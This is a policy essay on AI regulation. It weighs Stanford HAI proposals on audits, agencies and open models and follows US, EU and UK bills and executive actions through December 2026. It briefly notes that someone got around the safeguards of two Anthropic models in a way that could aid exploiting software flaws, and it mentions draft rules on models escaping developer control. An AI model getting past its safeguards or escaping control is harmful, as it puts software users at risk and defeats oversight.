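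Guha and colleagues use the law to show how hard it is to require audits without agreed standards, and point out that Pymetrics lobbied for the law. Later evidence suggests the more basic problem was that many employers published no audit at all, so the quality of the auditors hardly mattered. A body like the PCAOB would not fix this, because it supervises auditors, not companies that fail to hire one. The SEC makes public companies publish audited accounts. An AI audit law would need an agency to do the same job, and would have to say clearly which companies it covers.

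### Existing agencies or a new one

Guha and colleagues oppose creating a super-regulator, a single new agency with authority over AI in all sectors, because at least eight federal agencies already regulate some use of AI. The Department of Transportation oversees self-driving cars, for example, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau covers software that decides who gets a loan. A new agency would have to take over some of this work or coordinate with the agencies that do it, and it would know less than they do about cars or loans.

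A new agency would also struggle to find staff. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022. The Justice Department's program on civil rights and AI listed a single attorney and had asked for 24 full-time employees. But this shortage is also an argument for a central body. If the government can attract only a few dozen experts, putting them in one place may work better than giving each agency three or four.

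The authors accept part of this argument and suggest an office of AI experts in the executive branch to advise the other agencies. The proposal is inspired by the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 750 reports for Congress before it closed in 1995. The authors acknowledge that agencies might ignore the office if consulting it were optional, or resent it if consulting it were required.

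Guha and colleagues cite the Department of Homeland Security as a warning. Congress created it after the September 11 attacks by combining 22 agencies, and the brief says many people, including former officials of the department, think it made coordination worse. This is thin evidence for a general claim about reorganizations. The brief links to news articles, and the longer paper adds a law review article and a joke by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who compared presidents' reorganizations to fad diets. None of these sources shows how the 22 agencies would have performed separately. The department is also an extreme case, since an AI agency could begin with new duties and leave existing agencies intact.

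The case for a central body is strongest where no existing agency is clearly responsible, as with a foundation model that could help someone make a pathogen. Hadfield argues that governments may need to regulate such models directly, just as they regulate both electricity and the appliances that run on it. Hadfield's model registry would start small and build expertise, and could become a regulator if the evidence showed a need for one. This avoids a big reorganization at the start but still requires a new office.

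The Stanford recommendations also need an agency to carry them out. Some agency has to receive the incident reports, and Gailmard and colleagues mention that a "centralized AI office" might coordinate them. An AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would in effect be a new agency. In 2022 the PCAOB set 30 auditing standards, inspected more than 207 firms and reviewed over 800 audits, and an AI version would need the same scarce experts as a super-regulator would. It would also need a parent agency. The SEC oversees the PCAOB, but no federal agency has comparable authority over AI in general, and Guha and colleagues themselves doubt that the Federal Trade Commission has the capacity to run a large auditing program.

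The disagreement is therefore about how much power a new body should have. A small body that supervises auditors or sorts reports could leave decisions about cars and loans to the agencies that already make them. That position is reasonable even if Homeland Security did not fail, but it depends on existing agencies being willing to act, and their policies on AI have shifted since 2025.

### Who should settle the trade-offs

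Legislators often write that AI must be "fair" or "safe" and leave the details to others. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what its requirements mean in practice. Guha and colleagues think it is a mistake to delegate details that involve a choice between values. A technical committee can specify how to measure the rates at which hiring software selects different groups, but it has no special authority to decide how much accuracy an employer should give up to bring those rates closer together.

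Voters cannot hold a standards organization accountable, which Hadfield and Clark call a democratic limitation. Large companies are also likely to have the most influence, because sending one engineer to the meetings can cost a company over $300,000 a year, according to an estimate cited by Guha and colleagues.

Standards can also take a long time. The FBI and the government's standards institute, NIST, began research on matching fingerprints automatically in 1967. A standard for describing fingerprint ridges followed in 1986, and one that let different scanners work together in 1993. American airports and visa offices did not all collect ten fingerprints until 2008. Much of those 41 years went into inventing the technology and installing it. The 19 years from the first research to the first standard are a fairer measure, though they also include basic research. The example shows that useful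 standards need a body of evidence, but it is a poor guide to how long AI standards will take.

One objection is that Congress is even less suited to this work. Its members know less than the engineers, and a detailed statute may be out of date within a year. Guha and colleagues also concede that if legislators have to agree on the details, they may pass nothing, as happened with privacy.

Congress could decide what level of risk is acceptable, or which kind of unfairness matters most in hiring, and let experts decide how to measure it. Hadfield's example is a rule that an AI model must not raise the risk of a terrorist making a biological weapon above the risk from existing tools, a goal that ordinary citizens can debate. Gailmard and colleagues suggest expiration dates and regular reviews, which would force legislators to revisit these decisions as the technology changes.

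### Open models

Guha and colleagues also favor an open AI ecosystem, in which many people can study and build on advanced models. They fear that strict licensing would leave AI to a few large companies and make outside research impossible. They cite OSS-Fuzz, a cybersecurity project that has found more than 30,000 problems in open-source software. Big companies test their own AI systems before release, but several have had embarrassing failures within hours or days of launch. With an open model, experts anywhere can look for faults.

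How much they can find depends on what a developer releases. Developers of many "open" models release the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, but not the training data or the methods used to build the model. In an August 2026 article listed on Stanford HAI's *Privacy, Safety, Security* page, the institute's James Landay calls for fully open-source models instead.

The comparison with cybersecurity has a more serious weakness. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the developer can publish a patch, and most users want to install it. But if an open model turns out to help people make weapons, the developer can't recall the copies already downloaded, and anyone who wants that help will keep theirs. Guha and colleagues accept that openness may make misuse easier and that sensitive areas may need controls, but they reply that the tools for building AI are already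 available worldwide, so restrictions in one country may do little except hold back legitimate research. They also note that users can strip the safeguards from some closed models.

That reply is strongest for models that many developers can match. It is weaker for a new model well ahead of everything else available, because keeping it closed for even a year could give laboratories and governments time to prepare. Openness also limits what officials can do with the incident reports the authors want. When the FDA receives reports about a dangerous drug, it can get the drug off the market. If thousands of people had downloaded an open model, officials could warn the public and ask websites to stop hosting it, but existing copies would still work.

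## Bills and laws from 2024 to December 2026

None of the licensing plans proposed in 2023 became law. Over the next three years, most American rules on advanced AI required companies to report information. By late 2026, though, members of Congress were again proposing to let officials stop a model's release.

### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about two weeks before the Stanford brief came out. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to explain how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. This was what the Stanford brief calls registration, because officials received information but could not reject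 a model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished its rule on regular reports.

California's legislature tried a stronger approach in August 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that passed the same compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state attorney general could have sued, but developers would not have needed approval in advance. An early version created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Amendments replaced it with a nine-member board, and Anthropic then cautiously supported the bill, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for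 New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Guha and colleagues had made a similar point about thresholds, but he did not mention them in his veto message. On the day of the veto, he named Cuéllar, one of Guha's co-authors, as one of three experts who would help the state work out a better approach.

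### The California report and the state laws

The result was the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Cuéllar led the work with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Bommasani was a lead writer. Gailmard, Ho, Liang and Raji also contributed, so six of the eleven Stanford authors worked on it. The report recommended more public information from developers, protection for whistleblowers and an adverse event reporting system. It accepted compute thresholds but argued that they usually worked better combined with other measures. It did not endorse any particular bill.

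Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. The legislature endorsed the group's principles in the law's opening findings, so the authors' link to this law is well documented, although it is through a report with many other contributors. Anthropic (2025) also mentioned the group when it endorsed the bill, but said it would have preferred a federal law.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a report when they release a model, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not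 require developers to undergo an audit or get approval.

It is too early to say whether the incident reports are useful, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027. A low count would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that few incidents happened or that companies did not report them.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban. She said the law built on California's, so any link to the Stanford researchers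 is indirect.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires third-party audits (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Colorado, by contrast, repealed its broad AI law in May 2026, then replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions about people.

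### Federal agencies pull back

Guha and colleagues had advised Congress to rely on existing agencies, but several of these did less about AI after January 2025. That month the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on AI in hiring, which had explained how the 80 percent rule applied to software. In April an executive order told agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group. In May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that had told lenders they must explain a refusal of credit even if a complex algorithm made the decision.

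The laws behind the guidance remained in force, and private citizens could still sue under some of them. But an agency's expertise helps little if its leaders do not want to act. A new AI agency might not have done better, because the same president would have chosen its leaders. The state laws were less exposed to this problem because a change of president did not affect who enforced them.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body in 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead use an existing department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to join a Department of Energy testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. This is a form of control before deployment, but developers would have to take part in the program, not pass a test. The department would use what it learned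 to propose permanent rules to Congress. The bill does not refer to the Stanford authors. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### An improvised license

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary national security reviews of advanced models. Mills reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export license to give foreigners access to two models, Mythos and Fable. Someone had found a way around the models' safeguards that might have let users find and exploit software flaws.

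The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Commerce let about 100 trusted companies and agencies use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted all restrictions on June 30.

For 18 days, an existing agency used an old power to decide who could have two AI models. This shows that the government can act quickly without a new regulator. But nobody had set a standard in advance that the models had to meet. LawAI, a group of legal researchers, argued that the episode showed the need for a more transparent process with a sounder legal basis.

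### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had just released a draft of such a process, the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects well beyond model safety, such as workforce training and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written.

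In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text combines registration, reports and audits, with heavier duties for bigger companies:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
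- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the plan.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it must also hire an independent verification organization, which judges at least every six months whether the plan is good enough.

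A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The bill licenses the verification organizations but not the models, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed for private regulators. The AI company would still choose its verifier and presumably pay it, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. But the Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke the verifier's license if the models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous.

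Commerce could also issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days if the Secretary made a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison. Developers would not need permission to release a model, but officials could withdraw it before anyone was hurt. The orders would also apply to models that a company keeps for its own use, which a license to sell would not cover.

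The text addresses several problems that Guha and colleagues raised, but it does not cite them, and its drafters may have got the ideas elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can easily find without AI, which is close to Guha and colleagues' argument about bioweapons and Wikipedia. Its threshold counts the computation used to modify a model as well as to train it.

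The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models that need less computation.

Congress would also leave much of the hardest value judgment to the Under Secretary and the verifiers. The bill requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so they would have to decide, for example, how much medical progress would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills thousands of people. Guha and colleagues wanted legislators to make such choices.

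In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the FRONTIER Act the strongest safety proposal to date. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations and that the bill would override state safeguards.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. It too would require outside evaluators, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker. The main differences are these:

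| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a license from Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Commerce issues an order | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| Role of the courts | Can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful | Decide every question without deferring to Commerce |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce writes and updates them | Commerce cannot set any |
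| State powers | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Overrides similar rules and also stops states from suspending a model over such risks |

Under Anthropic's draft, the court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these figures match California's. The FRONTIER Act uses them too, so the dispute is mostly about who decides and how quickly.

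Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. This seems likely, given what happened when hiring companies commissioned their own audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

One reason to involve a court is that an official who can cut off a model without court approval could use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Commerce had cut off two of Anthropic's models that June without having to prove anything to a judge. The FRONTIER Act would offer little protection at first, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. But Anthropic's proposal would leave a dangerous model in use during the court case. A short emergency order followed by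 a prompt court hearing would deal with both problems better than either proposal.

Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also says the draft's rules on company security and on models that escape their developer's control are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, was a major obstacle to agreement. In March 2026 the White House said that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These included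 a California law that requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would instead place such duties mainly on the biggest developers. The FRONTIER Act then limited preemption to rules about catastrophic risk.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block an unsafe model, let the company challenge that decision in court, and override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

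Preemption had lost support by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. None would override stronger state laws, and all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. This regulator is a compromise on the idea of a super-regulator, since it would cover only advanced models.

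The MONITOR Act goes furthest. It would create a full licensing requirement, under which companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing, even though the order had ruled out mandatory licensing six months earlier. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. None of the three proposals had become law by December 4.

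### Delay in Europe, principles in Britain

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets strict duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Companies must test these systems, keep records and report serious incidents to the national authorities that enforce the rules. Most developers may check their own compliance, but some systems need approval from an outside body. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also notify the European Commission.

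The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay, it cited late technical standards from CEN and CENELEC. Those were not the only cause, since companies had also lobbied for more time and some countries had not yet appointed their enforcers. Still, the delay supports the warning about feasibility in *AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* better than the paper's own fingerprint example does, because legislators had set a deadline before anyone had agreed on how to comply.

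Britain has no general AI law. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Without such a law, British officials have no specific power to enforce these measures against an AI developer.

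### Limits agreed among companies

OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, also made a proposal that same day. They suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This resembles a license, except that the companies would agree on the rules among themselves. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits on how well a model predicts text. That may track general ability, but it does not directly measure whether a model is dangerous, so the plan risks the kind of regulatory mismatch that Stanford HAI's "AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" describes.

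Earlier that month, Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had set out a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They call for reforming institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. The Stanford article's advice to inspect laboratories and DNA suppliers fits this view.
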